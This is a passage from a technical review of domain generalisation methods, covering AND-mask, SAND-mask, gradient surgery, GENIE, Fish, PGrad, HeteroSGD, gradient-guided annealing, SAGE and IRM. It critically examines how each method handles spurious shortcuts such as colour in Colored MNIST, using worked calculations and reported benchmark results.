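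They argue from this that separate domains may not always be necessary. If grass appears in only 80% of cow pictures but a cow appears in all of them, the images alone are enough to rule out grass as the defining feature. They concede that their stricter notion of invariance could also discard the cow if some pictures labelled "cow" contained no cow. Colored MNIST has this problem, because colour matches the label more often than shape does in the pooled training images. In a linear model starting from zero, the average sign is 0.7 for colour and 0.5 for shape, so any image-level threshold that blocks colour also blocks shape. Resisting the memorisation of single images therefore does not guarantee resisting a shortcut that many images share.

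The last experiment used CoinRun, a platform game that generates new levels with different backgrounds and layouts but the same physics and goals. Parascandolo and colleagues trained a network to imitate a strong artificial player on 1,000 game states from each of 64 levels, then tested it on 2,000 states from 2,000 new levels. Each batch came from one level, so they compared gradient signs over time, using a running average. They tried 1,024 hyperparameter settings with the mask and 1,024 without it. Among the ten best runs of each kind, those with the mask had lower test loss. This is the most realistic of their tests, but they picked the best runs by loss on the test levels, which nobody would know in advance in domain generalisation.

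### Blocked components and the choice of threshold

Parascandolo and colleagues present the AND-mask as one possible way to make solutions more consistent, and write that it is "unlikely to be a practical algorithm for all applications". Shahtalebi and colleagues examined why it can fail. With n domains, each component has 2ⁿ possible sign patterns, and only two of them pass at τ = 1, which is two of eight with three domains. Fewer components may be blocked than this count suggests, since gradients from related data agree in sign more often than chance. But training can still enter what they call a dead zone, where the mask stops a parameter from receiving any new signal.

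Momentum can carry training out of such a zone, because the optimiser keeps moving in the direction of earlier gradients. On the spiral task, Shahtalebi and colleagues found that the AND-mask's accuracy depended strongly on the amount of momentum and that the method failed without any. Noise in the spiral coordinates also lowered its accuracy, and results varied between random starting points. The mask counts only the signs of gradients, so a tiny gradient influences it as much as a large one, even though a small disturbance can flip the tiny gradient's sign.

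Blocking an update also leaves the weight at its current value. In the linear example, the weights on the private cues started at zero and stayed there. A neural network starts with random weights, some of which already respond to shortcuts. This probably explains why the AND-mask worked most reliably on the spirals when combined with a penalty on large weights, which shrinks weights that the mask has frozen.

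Masking slows learning by design in directions where the domains differ. In the experiment with wrong labels, the masked network worked best with a learning rate five times that of the unmasked one. Parascandolo and colleagues also often found it helpful to enlarge the surviving components in each layer to make up for the missing ones.

The threshold is harder to choose because its best value varied between tasks: 1 on the spirals, 0.2 on CIFAR-10 with wrong labels, and between 0.36 and 0.47 in the five best CoinRun runs. There is no obvious default, and validation on source data may favour the wrong value. In the linear example, a threshold of 0.5 or less leads to the ERM solution, which is more accurate on held-out source data than the f1 rule, so training-domain validation would select the low threshold and bring the shortcuts back. This problem doesn't arise with the spirals because they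 determine the label completely, so the invariant solution also fits the source data.

### Weighing magnitudes as well as signs

SAND-mask, short for smoothed AND-mask, replaces the yes-or-no decision with a weight between 0 and 1. For each component, Shahtalebi and colleagues set

m = max(0, tanh[(s − τ)/σ²]),

where s is the absolute value of the average sign and σ² is the variance of the domain gradients divided by their squared mean. The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. A component therefore gets a weight near 1 if the signs agree and the magnitudes are similar, and a smaller weight if the magnitudes are far apart.

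With three domains and τ = 0.9, SAND-mask gives gradients of 1, 2 and 3 a weight of 0.54. It gives a weight of only 0.06 to gradients of 0.1, 0.1 and 2.8, which come almost entirely from one domain. The AND-mask would pass both sets in full. SAND-mask is therefore better at suppressing a cue that is strong in one domain and happens to have the same gradient sign in the others. The threshold has to stay below 1, because at τ = 1 the numerator is never positive and the formula blocks every component, even those with full agreement.

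Comparing magnitudes does not help much with the colour in Colored MNIST. At the first step of a linear model, the pulls towards colour in the two source domains (0.8 and 0.6) have the same sign, so the AND-mask keeps them, and SAND-mask with τ = 0.9 gives them a weight above 0.99. In the experiments, SAND-mask clearly beat the AND-mask on this dataset only when hyperparameters were chosen on the test domain (62.3% against 58.6%). On the spirals with training-domain validation, it scored 49.2%, against 88.0% for the AND-mask.

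Shahtalebi and colleagues point out that neither mask changes the loss, so there is no signal to stop training once the model has learned the invariant features. Training keeps lowering the source loss through whichever gradient components pass the mask, even if this harms performance on new domains.

### Gradient surgery

Mansilla, Echeveste and colleagues (2021), in *Domain Generalization via Gradient Surgery*, came to a similar rule from multi-task learning, in which one network learns several tasks whose gradients can conflict. They treat each domain as a task. When all domains give a gradient component the same sign, both of their methods sum its gradients across domains. When the signs conflict, Agr-Sum sets the component to zero, while Agr-Rand draws a random number with mean zero, scaled to the average size of the components that agree, so that no weight stays frozen. Apart from its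 scale, the Agr-Sum update is the same as that of an AND-mask with τ = 1.

To check that domains conflict, Mansilla and colleagues compared the gradients of individual images from the same class during ordinary training. On average, gradients pointed in more similar directions (had a higher cosine similarity) when the images came from the same domain than when they came from different domains. Shortcuts would produce this difference, but a sketch and a photograph of a dog could also give different gradients because a network needs different strokes and textures to recognise each.

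They then fine-tuned AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, on three domains at a time and tested it on the fourth, with 20 runs for each combination. They also included PCGrad, an earlier method from multi-task learning. If two gradients have a negative inner product, PCGrad removes from one the part that points against the other. Average accuracies (%) over the held-out domains were:

| Dataset | Plain training | Agr-Sum | Agr-Rand | PCGrad |
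|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 63.9 | 65.8 | 65.3 | 63.8 |
| OfficeHome | 44.7 | 46.1 | 46.0 | 44.7 |
| VLCS | 70.7 | 70.6 | 70.5 | 71.0 |

The gains on PACS and OfficeHome were modest, but Agr-Sum was significantly better than plain training on three of the four held-out domains in each. Masking brought no overall benefit on VLCS, where every domain is photographic. Agr-Rand did no better than Agr-Sum, so frozen weights were probably not a serious problem in these short runs from a pretrained network. PCGrad may have changed little because two gradients can point in similar directions overall even when many of their components have opposite signs.

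Blocking parts of an update might improve generalisation simply by making the training data harder to fit. Mansilla and colleagues tested this by applying the same rules to three batches from a single, randomly chosen domain at each step. For three of the four held-out domains in PACS, this gave lower accuracy than taking the batches from three different domains. The result supports the idea that disagreement between domains is useful information, although the control also changed the mix of data used for each update.

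### Rebalancing the parameters

Cho, Kim and Kim (2025), in *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization*, argue that methods that follow a common gradient direction can reinforce shortcuts if shortcuts dominate that direction. They apply this criticism to the AND-mask and SAND-mask, among others. It is plausible for a cue like colour in Colored MNIST, which pulls the gradient the same way in both source domains, but they assert it in their introduction and do not isolate the effect in an experiment.

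Their alternative is an optimiser called GENIE, which prevents a few parameters from dominating the update. It uses the one-step generalisation ratio, a measure from 2020 work by Liu and colleagues. The ratio is the expected fall in loss on fresh data after one update, divided by the expected fall on the training data. A value near 1 means that almost all of the improvement carries over. For plain gradient descent with N training examples, it is

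R = 1 − (1/N) · Σⱼ wⱼ/(rⱼ + 1/N).

Here wⱼ is parameter j's share of the total expected squared gradient. The signal-to-noise ratio rⱼ is the squared mean of the parameter's gradient across examples, divided by the gradient's variance. R is low when parameters with large but noisy gradients account for most of the update.

GENIE multiplies each component by a preconditioner, which is a separate scaling factor for each parameter:

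pⱼ = (rⱼ + 1/N)/E[gⱼ²].

Dividing by the expected squared gradient removes the advantage of parameters with large gradients, and the numerator favours parameters with steady gradients. Suppose N = 100 and a model has two parameters. The first has a mean gradient of 1 with variance 100, and the second has a mean gradient of 0.1 with variance 0.01. Plain gradient descent moves the first ten times as far as the second, and R is 0.50. With the preconditioner, the second moves about a thousand times as far as the first, and R rises to 0.98.

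The working version estimates the means and variances from running averages and limits the effect of very small variances. It also adds random noise, an idea that Cho and colleagues take from gradient surgery, and sets a random selection of components to zero. Their ablation on PACS, which adds the parts of the method in different combinations, gave these accuracies:

- ERM with Adam: 84.2%
- preconditioning alone: 87.4%
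- preconditioning and noise: 85.0%
- preconditioning and random zeros: 85.1%
- all three: 88.4%

Preconditioning seems to provide most of the gain. Adding either noise or random zeros alone lowered the score by more than two points, but adding both raised it by one, and the paper does not explain why. The full method scored 87.8% in the paper's main comparison on the same dataset, so a one-point difference means little. The size of the improvement over ERM is also uncertain, because the ERM figures for the individual domains match results that Cho and colleagues credit elsewhere to an earlier study.

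GENIE does not use domain labels. When Cho and colleagues trained on one PACS domain at a time and tested on the others, GENIE averaged 69.5%, against 64.3% for Adam. Each run had only one source domain, so at least in this setting the gain cannot have come from comparing domains. The theory does not involve domains either, because the ratio assumes that the fresh data come from the same distribution as the training data.

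A shortcut that is common across the training data can therefore have a high signal-to-noise ratio. In a linear model of Colored MNIST whose weights start at zero, the ratio is 0.96 for colour and 0.33 for shape. In the first step, plain gradient descent moves the colour weight 1.4 times as far as the shape weight. The preconditioner, as derived and without the limits used in practice, would move the colour weight about 2.1 times as far as the shape weight.

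## Fixing the update by stepping domain by domain or seeking agreement

The AND-mask compares the domain gradients at a single setting of the parameters and then edits their average. Fish, PGrad and HeteroSGD instead step through the domains one at a time, computing each domain's gradient at the parameters reached by the previous step, though they use these steps differently. Gradient-guided annealing and SAGE keep the averaged gradient but add random changes, aiming to reach parameters where the domain gradients agree.

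### Fish and the inner product of gradients

Shi and colleagues build Fish on the inner product of two domain gradients, G₁ · G₂, which multiplies their matching components and adds up the results. A small step of size η down the gradient of the first domain changes the loss on the second by about −η(G₁ · G₂). If the inner product is positive, a step that helps one domain also helps the other. They therefore subtract the inner products from the ERM loss, which gives the objective

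L(θ) − λ · (mean of Gᵢ · Gⱼ over all pairs of domains),

where L is the average loss and λ sets the weight of the reward for agreement.

In their linear example, the private cues f2 and f3 add nothing to the inner product, because each has a zero gradient in one domain. With all weights at zero, the invariant feature f1 contributes 0.18 × 0.18 = 0.032 and the bias contributes another 0.005.

Minimising this objective directly requires second derivatives of the loss, which are expensive for a large network. Fish avoids them by repeating three steps:

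1. Make a copy of the model.
2. Go through the source domains in random order and take one gradient step of size α on a batch from each, starting every step from where the previous one left the copy.
3. Move the original parameters a fraction ε of the way towards the final position of the copy.

A Taylor expansion shows why this rewards agreement. Suppose there are two domains, with gradients g₁ and g₂ at the starting point. The first step moves the copy by −αg₁. At the new position, the gradient of the second domain is approximately g₂ − αH₂g₁, where H₂ is the Hessian of the second domain's loss. The two steps together therefore change the parameters by

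−α(g₁ + g₂) + α²H₂g₁.

In the opposite order, the last term is α²H₁g₂. Because Fish shuffles the domains, the average change is

−α(g₁ + g₂) + (α²/2)(H₂g₁ + H₁g₂) = −α(g₁ + g₂) + (α²/2)∇(g₁ · g₂).

The equality is the product rule for derivatives. The first term is the ERM step, and the second moves the parameters uphill on the inner product. (One line of the published derivation has the opposite sign on the second term, but the lines around it have the right one.)

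Shi and colleagues prove that, as α goes to zero, the direction of what remains of the Fish update after removing its ERM part approaches the direction that increases the inner product fastest. The proof doesn't cover the size of what remains. Dividing the expression above by 2α shows that two-domain Fish approximately descends L − (α/4)(g₁ · g₂), so the reward for agreement shrinks with the inner step size. Shi and colleagues also derive a version with an adjustable weight, try several values on six WILDS datasets, and find that the choice makes little difference, so it is unclear how much Fish's results depend on the strength of this reward.

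An inner product also grows when the gradients get longer, even if their directions stay the same. In the linear example with all weights at zero, one pass of Fish's inner steps raises the weight on f1 by about 0.36α − 0.014α² and the weight on each private cue by about 0.20α − 0.0055α². With α = 1, the α² correction slows f1 by 3.8% and the private cues by 2.8%. It slows f1, the invariant feature, slightly more because learning f1 shrinks the gradient that the two domains share, which lowers the inner product. When Shi and colleagues optimise their objective directly, they normalise the inner product to stop the gradients from exploding, which also stops it from growing with gradient length. The inner-product term in the Fish expansion is not normalised.

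Their results on the linear example fit this account. Fish ends with a weight of 0.4 on f1, 0.2 on each private cue and a bias of −0.4, all far smaller than the ERM weights of around 3. As logistic weights, they give inputs with f1 and a private cue only a 0.55 probability of label 1, although their label is always 1. Fish's accuracy is 93% in every domain, but an ERM model stopped after one step also has small weights and reaches 93%. The example therefore doesn't show whether Fish's result comes from a preference for f1 or from the effect of stopping early.

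The objective also doesn't move a model away from a solution that is optimal for every source domain, because all the domain gradients are zero there, and so is the gradient of their inner product. The "f2 or f3" model approaches such a point as its weights grow. Fish might steer training elsewhere before then, in which case the starting point would matter. The evidence is mixed. To save time on the larger WILDS datasets, Shi and colleagues trained with ERM first and then switched to Fish. Fish worked best on the tumour slides when it started from an ERM model that had not yet converged, but on satellite images of land use it worked best from a converged one.

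Stronger evidence for Fish comes from CDSprites-N, the dataset of coloured shapes on which it succeeded with batches grouped by domain and failed with random groups. On the same dataset, Reptile, the earlier algorithm that inspired Fish, stayed at 50% test accuracy for every number of domains. Reptile takes all the steps of an inner loop on batches from the same domain, which rewards agreement within a domain. Shi and colleagues also tracked the normalised inner product between gradients from different domains during training with 15 domains. It rose under Fish and stayed level under ERM, so Fish does increase agreement on this task, even if the small-step theory doesn't predict by how much.

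Fish is less suited to data with many domains, where Shi and colleagues say it struggles to outperform ERM. Visiting every domain in each inner loop would take too long, so they sample a few. On the WILDS camera traps they used 10 of 245 training cameras at a time, so any given pair of cameras appears together in only about one loop in 660. Comparisons between any two cameras are therefore rare and noisy, which may be part of why Fish struggles.

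### PGrad and the main directions of a path

PGrad also takes one step per domain on a copy of the model, but it uses the whole path instead of only the end point. Wang and colleagues expect most of the movement along the path to come from the signal shared by all domains, and little from domain-specific noise. They separate the two with principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which a set of points varies most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on.

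With n source domains, the path has n + 1 points, including the start. PGrad subtracts their mean and finds the principal components. A network may have millions of parameters, but the calculation needs only a matrix with n + 1 rows and columns, because the components must lie in the space that the points span. The starting point must be included because, with two domains, omitting it would leave only the step between the other two points, and the first domain's gradient would be lost.

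A principal component has no preferred sign, since a line of greatest variation runs both ways. PGrad takes the vector from the end of the path back to the start as a reference, because it points roughly uphill on the loss, and flips any component that has a negative inner product with it. It then weights the components by their variance, adds them up and gives the result the length of the reference vector:

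∇ₚ = ‖r‖ · Σ (vᵢ/‖v‖) · wᵢ.

In this formula, r is the reference, wᵢ is a component with its sign corrected, and vᵢ is the variance along it. The sum covers only the k leading components, and ‖v‖ is the norm of the vector of their variances. The model then takes an ordinary descent step along ∇ₚ. The length correction makes the updates shrink as the path gets shorter, whereas fixed-length steps could make the loss fluctuate late in training.

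A variant called PGrad-B splits each domain's batch into B smaller batches and treats each one as a separate domain. This makes the path longer and can also filter out noise from the choice of examples within a domain.

Wang and colleagues tested the cut-off on PACS. Average accuracies (%) over the four held-out domains were:

| Cut-off k | PGrad | PGrad-B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.9 | 86.1 |
| 2 | 84.4 | 86.4 |
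| 3 | 85.3 | – |
| 4 | 85.1 | 87.0 |
| 7 | – | 86.5 |

They read the rise and fall in each column as a sign that some components carry useful signal and the last ones carry domain-specific noise. That can't explain PGrad's fall from 85.3 to 85.1, because training on three domains gives a path of four points, and four centred points have at most three components with any variance. Any further component would get a weight of zero, so k = 3 and k = 4 give the same update. In the paper's formula, k = 2 already includes all three components, so the differences among the last three PGrad scores would be due to chance. Almost all of the gap between k = 2 and k = 3 comes from one held-out domain, where the scores are 74.0 ± 1.5 and 77.2 ± 1.1.

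The PGrad-B column is a fairer test because its path of ten points has up to nine components. In that column, k = 4 beats k = 7 by half a point, but the uncertainties on single held-out domains are as large as 1.5 points, so the result only weakly supports discarding the smaller components.

The linear example gives a way to check the rationale by calculation. Suppose that there are two domains and that their gradients, g₁ and g₂, stay constant along the path. Measured in units of the step size, the three points are 0, −g₁ and −g₁ − g₂. After centring, the sum of their outer products (which gives the variation in every direction) is

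½ · ssᵀ + ⅙ · ddᵀ, with s = g₁ + g₂ and d = g₁ − g₂.

If the two gradients have the same length, s and d are perpendicular and are the two principal components. The top one is s unless the gradients conflict strongly, with a cosine similarity below −0.5. When s is the top component, keeping only that component gives the direction of the ERM step, because s is twice the averaged gradient.

The two gradients in the linear example have the same length. The variation is 0.115 along s and 0.013 along d, so the top component lies along s. It moves the weights on f1, f2 and f3 in the ratio 0.18 : 0.10 : 0.10, exactly as ERM does, so each private cue keeps its share. Truncation removes the difference between the domains, which would raise the weight of one private cue and lower the other. Since s and d are perpendicular, the reference vector can't determine the sign of this component. Averaging had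 already cancelled this difference, but it left half of each cue, which is part of s.

The calculation covers only this simple case. If one gradient is longer, the top component points more towards it, which could strengthen a shortcut in that domain. With three domains and nearly parallel gradients, the top component weights them 3 : 4 : 3 by their place on the path, and shuffling the order evens out these weights over many updates. Real losses are curved, so each gradient depends on the steps before it. The path then contains the extra term that makes Fish reward agreement, and the calculation does not show how PGrad changes that term's effect.

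Wang and colleagues give evidence that taking the steps in sequence matters. In a variant that computed every domain gradient at the same starting point, subtracting the mean removed much of the shared direction, and test accuracy on OfficeHome was lower. On VLCS, the source domains' losses fell smoothly and together under PGrad, whereas under ERM the loss on one domain sometimes rose as another fell, especially late in training. Smoother training is useful in itself, but it does not show that the model has dropped a shortcut, because a shortcut that helps in every source domain also lowers all their losses together.

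### Large steps on one domain at a time

If ε is 1, Fish is stochastic gradient descent that takes each batch from one domain and visits every domain before repeating any. Xu, Gu and Fang (2024), in *The Implicit Bias of Heterogeneity towards Invariance*, study a similar procedure, HeteroSGD, which draws one domain at random for each step. They compare it with pooled training, in which each batch mixes examples from different domains. Neither has a mask, a penalty or any other term for invariance. The expansion behind Fish assumes small steps, whereas HeteroSGD depends on large ones.

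The model multiplies its parameters together, and this gives it different dynamics from a linear model. In the simplest case, it has one parameter u for each signal, and its prediction depends on u². Let s be the strength of the signal in the current batch, so that the loss for this signal is lowest at u² = s. Up to a constant that can be absorbed into the step size η, a gradient step gives

u ← [1 + η(s − u²)] · u.

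Training starts from a very small u, so u² is negligible at first and each step multiplies u by about 1 + ηs. Pooled training uses the average strength s across domains in every step, while HeteroSGD multiplies u by a different factor for each domain.

If a cue has strength 2.5 in one domain and −1.5 in the other, its average strength is 0.5, so with η = 0.5 pooled training multiplies u by 1.25 at every step and the cue grows. Stepping domain by domain instead multiplies u by 2.25 on the first domain and by 0.25 on the second, so each pair of steps leaves u at 0.56 of its previous size. After ten pairs, the cue has shrunk to about 0.3% of its initial size, whereas twenty pooled steps would have made it 87 times larger.

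Other kinds of cue do not shrink. With the same step size, the parameter changes by these factors over two steps:

| Signal | Strength in each domain | Two pooled steps | One step on each domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | 1 and 1 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Reversing cue | 2.5 and −1.5 | 1.56 | 0.56 |
| Varying-strength cue | 0.8 and 0.6 | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| One-domain cue | 1 and 0 | 1.56 | 1.50 |

In this early phase, a cue whose correlation with the label is never negative in any training domain has no factor below 1, so alternating between domains can't shrink it. Colour in Colored MNIST is such a cue, as are private cues like f2 and f3. HeteroSGD therefore helps with cues that reverse between domains and that averaging only partly cancels.

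Step size matters because the product of the two factors for the reversing cue is 1 + η − 3.75η², which is below 1 only if η is greater than about 0.27. With η = 0.1, the factors are 1.25 and 0.85, so the cue grows. The −3.75η² term is negative because it comes from multiplying the two strengths, which have opposite signs. The same second-order term favours a positive inner product in Fish, but with large steps it outweighs the averaged pull.

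When the domains come in random order, u shrinks in a typical run, but its average over many runs still grows by a factor of 1.25 per step, because u becomes very large in the few runs that happen to draw the favourable domain often. Xu and colleagues plot both the average size of the cue, which rises, and the average of its size to the power 0.1, which falls because the small power gives less weight to the rare large runs.

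Their theorem covers a larger version called matrix sensing, in which the model must recover a matrix from many random measurements. The true response is the sum of an invariant matrix, which is the same in every domain, and a spurious matrix that varies. The model represents its estimate as UUᵀ and starts with U close to zero. The same mathematics describes a network with one hidden layer whose units square their inputs. Under the theorem's assumptions, HeteroSGD has a probability above 99% of recovering the invariant matrix with a small error. A companion result shows that pooled training converges to the invariant matrix plus the average spurious matrix. It never comes close to the invariant matrix during training, so stopping early would not help.

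The theorem has four main assumptions:

- The invariant and spurious matrices have low rank and occupy almost perpendicular directions.
- The spurious directions are the same in every domain and hardly interact with one another.
- Each batch has enough measurements to determine any low-rank matrix closely.
- The strength of every spurious signal varies greatly between domains compared with its average.

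The last assumption is very strict. Let M₁ be an upper limit on the strength of any spurious signal, and let M₂ be a lower limit on the ratio of its variance across domains to one plus the absolute value of its mean. The theorem requires a step size between 24/M₂ and 1/(64M₁), which exists only if M₂ is more than 1,536 times M₁. But the variance can't exceed M₁², so M₁ must be above 1,536, while the invariant signals have a strength of 1. For a cue that is never negative, the variance is at most M₁ times the mean, so M₂ is always less than M₁ and no step size qualifies. The worked example, with strengths of 2.5 and −1.5, is also far outside the theorem's range.

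These constants come from the method of proof, and the simulations show the effect under much milder conditions. Xu and colleagues used 100 × 100 matrices with one invariant and one spurious signal. The invariant signal had a strength of 1 and the spurious one 1 − M or 1 + M, so both averaged 1. With a step size of 0.05, the model learned both signals when M was small and only the invariant one when M was above about 5, the point at which the spurious strengths are −4 and 6.

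The rule for u puts the break-even point slightly higher, at M = 6.4. At M = 5 the cue still grows, but so slowly that it is only about 16 times its initial size when the invariant signal has grown a thousandfold. The cue is still negligible when training stops soon afterwards, so success near the threshold depends partly on the stopping time. In another set of runs, with M fixed, the spurious signal disappeared at step sizes of 0.05 and above but not at smaller ones. A direct comparison with three invariant and two spurious signals also matched the theory, with pooled training fitting both kinds.

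Xu and colleagues suggest that this effect partly explains why special methods for invariance may be unnecessary in practice. But the effect can't explain ERM's results on DomainBed, where every update mixes the source domains. The simulations also don't include a deep network or real images.

### Searching for parameters where gradients agree

Early in training, before each update, gradient-guided annealing searches for nearby parameters at which the domain gradients conflict less. Ballas and Diou borrow the idea from simulated annealing, an optimisation method that makes random changes and accepts or rejects each one.

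In their example of points in a plane, the ERM boundary depended on both coordinates. The model trained with annealing relies mostly on the horizontal coordinate, which gives the class. It classifies the unseen domain well, though its training loss is slightly higher. This result also comes from a single run, so it shows that a search can reach the better boundary but doesn't measure how often that happens.

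The experiments on images start from a network pretrained on ImageNet and train it normally for a short time, usually 100 steps. For the next 100 mini-batches, the method does the following:

1. Compute the gradient of each source domain on the batch and find the lowest cosine similarity between any two of them.
2. Add a small random number to every parameter and compute the loss and the similarity again.
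3. Keep the new parameters if the similarity has gone up and the loss has not risen by 0.1 or more.
4. After 250 such attempts, take an ordinary step along the averaged gradient.

Ordinary training then continues to the end. Each change the search accepts can raise the loss by almost 0.1 from its level after the previous accepted change, so the total increase during a search can be larger. On PACS the search runs in two blocks, after 100 and after 1,500 steps, and on TerraIncognita it starts after 500 steps.

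With 250 attempts for each of 100 batches, the search evaluates the domain gradients 25,000 times, while a normal training run on most of these datasets has 5,000 steps. If an attempt takes about as much computation as a training step, the whole run takes six times as much computation as ERM, or about 2.7 times as much on DomainNet, where training has 15,000 steps. Ballas and Diou list this overhead as a limitation, along with the need for domain labels and a dependence on batch size, since small batches give a noisy measure of agreement.

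On VLCS, the similarity between domain gradients jumped during the search and stayed higher afterwards, whereas under ERM it fell as the loss went down. On PACS, the method worked best with very small perturbations early in training. Larger perturbations lowered accuracy, and even smaller ones brought it back towards the level of ERM. This analysis varies the size and timing of the perturbations, so it doesn't separate the benefit of choosing them by agreement from that of adding noise to the parameters.

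The argument for using agreement as a guide also has a gap. Ballas and Diou reason that if a model's internal representation does not depend on the domain, its expected loss and gradient must be the same in every domain, so agreement is necessary for invariance. But equal outputs do not guarantee equal gradients, because a weight's gradient also depends on the input that the weight multiplies.

In the linear example, the best model that uses only f1 gives every input with f1 a probability of 0.86 and treats all domains alike. In the first domain, its gradient is zero for f1 and 0.4 × (0.86 − 1) = −0.056 for f2. In the second, it is zero for f1 and −0.056 for f3. The two gradients have a cosine similarity of 0, compared with 0.48 before training. A search for higher agreement would therefore rank the untrained model above the invariant one. The limit on the loss prevents a return to the untrained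 model, but nothing in the search identifies f1 as the feature to keep.

Wang and colleagues also found that closer agreement between domain gradients did not bring better generalisation. In the run they plot, Fish aligned the gradients more closely than PGrad did, but PGrad's test accuracy was at least as high throughout.

### Adding noise where gradients conflict

Ballas and Diou (2026), in *Flatness and Gradient Alignment Are Both Necessary*, replace the computationally heavy search with noise that depends on how much the domain gradients disagree. Their method, SAGE, also aims for flat solutions, where small changes in the parameters raise the loss only slightly. A theorem on expected loss in new domains motivates both gradient alignment and flatness.

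To find flatter regions of the loss, SAGE modifies sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). SAM moves the parameters a short way uphill along the gradient, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient at the original position. If the loss rises steeply nearby, the gradient at the uphill point is large and pushes the model away from the sharp region. The uphill move mostly follows the largest components of the gradient, so SAM hardly tests for sharpness in other directions.

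SAGE gives these directions equal weight. The gradient for one layer of weights is a matrix G, which singular value decomposition writes as UΣVᵀ. The matrices U and V contain directions, and the diagonal matrix Σ contains their magnitudes. SAGE sets all the magnitudes to 1 and moves the layer's weights W by

ρ · ‖W‖ · UVᵀ,

where ‖W‖ is the overall size of the weights and ρ is a setting. If a gradient has magnitudes of 10 and 0.1, SAM moves 100 times further in one direction than in the other, whereas SAGE moves equally far in both. Five rounds of matrix multiplication give a close enough approximation to UVᵀ without the full decomposition. Scaling by ‖W‖ keeps the size of the test in proportion when a layer's weights grow or shrink.

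To seek agreement between domains, SAGE computes S, the average cosine similarity between pairs of domain gradients, and adds random noise to the gradient from the uphill point. The noise has the same scale, c(1 − S), in every direction. This scale is zero when the gradients point the same way, c when they are perpendicular on average, and would be 2c if two gradients were exactly opposed. In a two-dimensional illustration, the noise moves the model from a minimum where the gradients conflict to one where they agree, while ERM, SAM and a method with constant noise stay in the first minimum.

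Because the noise averages to zero, the expected direction of the update is still the averaged gradient at the uphill point. On average, the update therefore still pushes the model towards a shortcut, and the noise can only make training less likely to stay where the domains conflict. The noise is also almost absent for the colour shortcut in Colored MNIST. At the first step of a linear model, the gradients of the two source domains have a cosine similarity of 0.99, which makes the noise about one hundredth as large as it would be if they were perpendicular.

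Ballas and Diou measured what each part of SAGE contributes on OfficeHome, using an image network pretrained on pictures and their captions. The accuracies were:

- SAGE: 87.1%
- without the noise: 86.8%
- without scaling by the size of the weights: 86.6%
- without equalising the magnitudes: 86.3%
- Muon, an existing optimiser that also equalises gradient magnitudes: 85.5%

Removing the noise lowers the score by 0.3 points, less than removing either of the other two parts. The noise is the only part that uses the differences between domains, so most of SAGE's advantage in this ablation comes from the uphill step, which treats the source data as a whole. The results have no error ranges, and a difference of 0.3 points could easily be chance.

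Ballas and Diou describe the connection between SAGE and their theorem as "motivational rather than formal". They have not proved that the uphill step reduces the part of the expected loss that depends on curvature, or that the noise reduces the part that depends on disagreement between domains. They suggest that future methods could estimate both parts and penalise them directly.

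## Changing the objective instead of the update

Under ERM, the averaged gradient is the gradient of the average loss, so each step lowers the quantity training is meant to minimise. If a model that uses a shortcut has a lower average loss than one that doesn't, better optimisation only leads to the shortcut sooner. People who make this argument want to change the objective instead of the update.

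Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, reduce Colored MNIST to a problem small enough to check by hand. They replace each image with two ±1 numbers, one for the class of the digit's shape and one for its colour, and keep the original match rates (75% for shape, and 90%, 80% and 10% for colour). The loss is half the squared error. Across the two source domains, the best prediction from colour alone is 0.7 times the colour, and the best from shape alone is 0.5 times the shape. Their losses are:

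| Prediction | Source domain, colour 90% right | Source domain, colour 80% right | Test domain, colour 10% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 × colour | 0.185 | 0.325 | 1.305 |
| 0.5 × shape | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

Colour has the lower loss in both source domains, with an average of 0.255 against 0.375. The best predictor that uses both features averages 0.218 and still follows colour.

Gradient methods can work without changing the objective, because training need not end at the lowest average loss. In Shi and colleagues' linear example, the AND-mask keeps the model at the f1 rule although "f2 or f3" has a lower loss, and large steps on one domain at a time can shrink a cue that pooled training would keep. These methods work against cues whose gradient vanishes or changes sign in some domain, but not against colour in Colored MNIST, whose gradients have the same sign in both source domains.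 Another advantage of a new objective is that we can work out its minimum in advance, whereas the end point of a masked update depends on the path that training takes.

### One classifier for every domain

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, splits a model into a representation Φ, which turns an input into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. It minimises

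L₁(w∘Φ) + … + Lₙ(w∘Φ),

but only over pairs in which w is the best possible classifier on top of Φ in every source domain at once. With squared or cross-entropy loss, the best classifier predicts the average label for each value of the features. The condition therefore requires inputs with the same features to have the same average label in every domain where they occur.

Colour fails this test because, when it indicates +1, the average label is 0.8 in one source domain and 0.6 in the other, so the two domains need different classifiers. Shape passes, since the average label when it indicates +1 is 0.5 in both domains. A representation that discards the whole input also passes, because the best constant prediction is zero in both domains, but its loss is 0.5, compared with 0.375 for shape, so IRM selects shape.

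Finding the best classifier for every candidate representation would mean solving one optimisation problem inside another. The practical version, IRMv1, treats the whole network as Φ and multiplies its output by a number w that stays at 1. It then minimises

Σᵢ [Lᵢ(Φ) + λ · (dLᵢ(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)²].

The derivative is zero when scaling all the predictions up or down would not lower the domain's loss. For 0.7 × colour, it is 0.7 × (0.7 − 0.8) = −0.07 in one source domain and +0.07 in the other, so larger predictions would lower the loss in the first and smaller ones would lower it in the second. For 0.5 × shape, it is zero in both. The squared derivative for colour is only 0.0049, while its average loss is 0.12 lower than that of shape, so shape has the better score only when λ exceeds about 24.

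Arjovsky and colleagues trained small neural networks on the actual images, with ten runs per method. IRM was less accurate than ERM on the source domains (70.8% against 87.4%) but much more accurate on the test domain (66.9% against 17.1%). Its test accuracy was about six points below that of the network trained with ERM on grey images.

The choice of hyperparameters makes this result less impressive. Kamath and colleagues point out that Arjovsky and colleagues chose IRM's hyperparameters by the lowest accuracy across all three domains, including the test domain, but set ERM's arbitrarily. Kamath and colleagues repeated the comparison with squared loss and 100 random sets of hyperparameters. IRMv1 usually had a much lower test loss than ERM, but the run with the best training objective did notably worse on the test domain than a model that always predicts zero.

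Accuracy on held-out source data is no better for selecting models, because it favours those that use colour. Salaudeen and Koyejo (2024), in *Causally Inspired Regularization Enables Domain General Representations*, selected models this way on Colored MNIST, holding out each of the three domains in turn. ERM, IRM, V-REx and GroupDRO all averaged about 52% accuracy and scored about 10% on their worst domain.

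### Comparing losses across domains

GroupDRO, from 2019 work by Sagawa and colleagues, minimises the loss on the worst source domain:

maxᵢ Lᵢ(θ).

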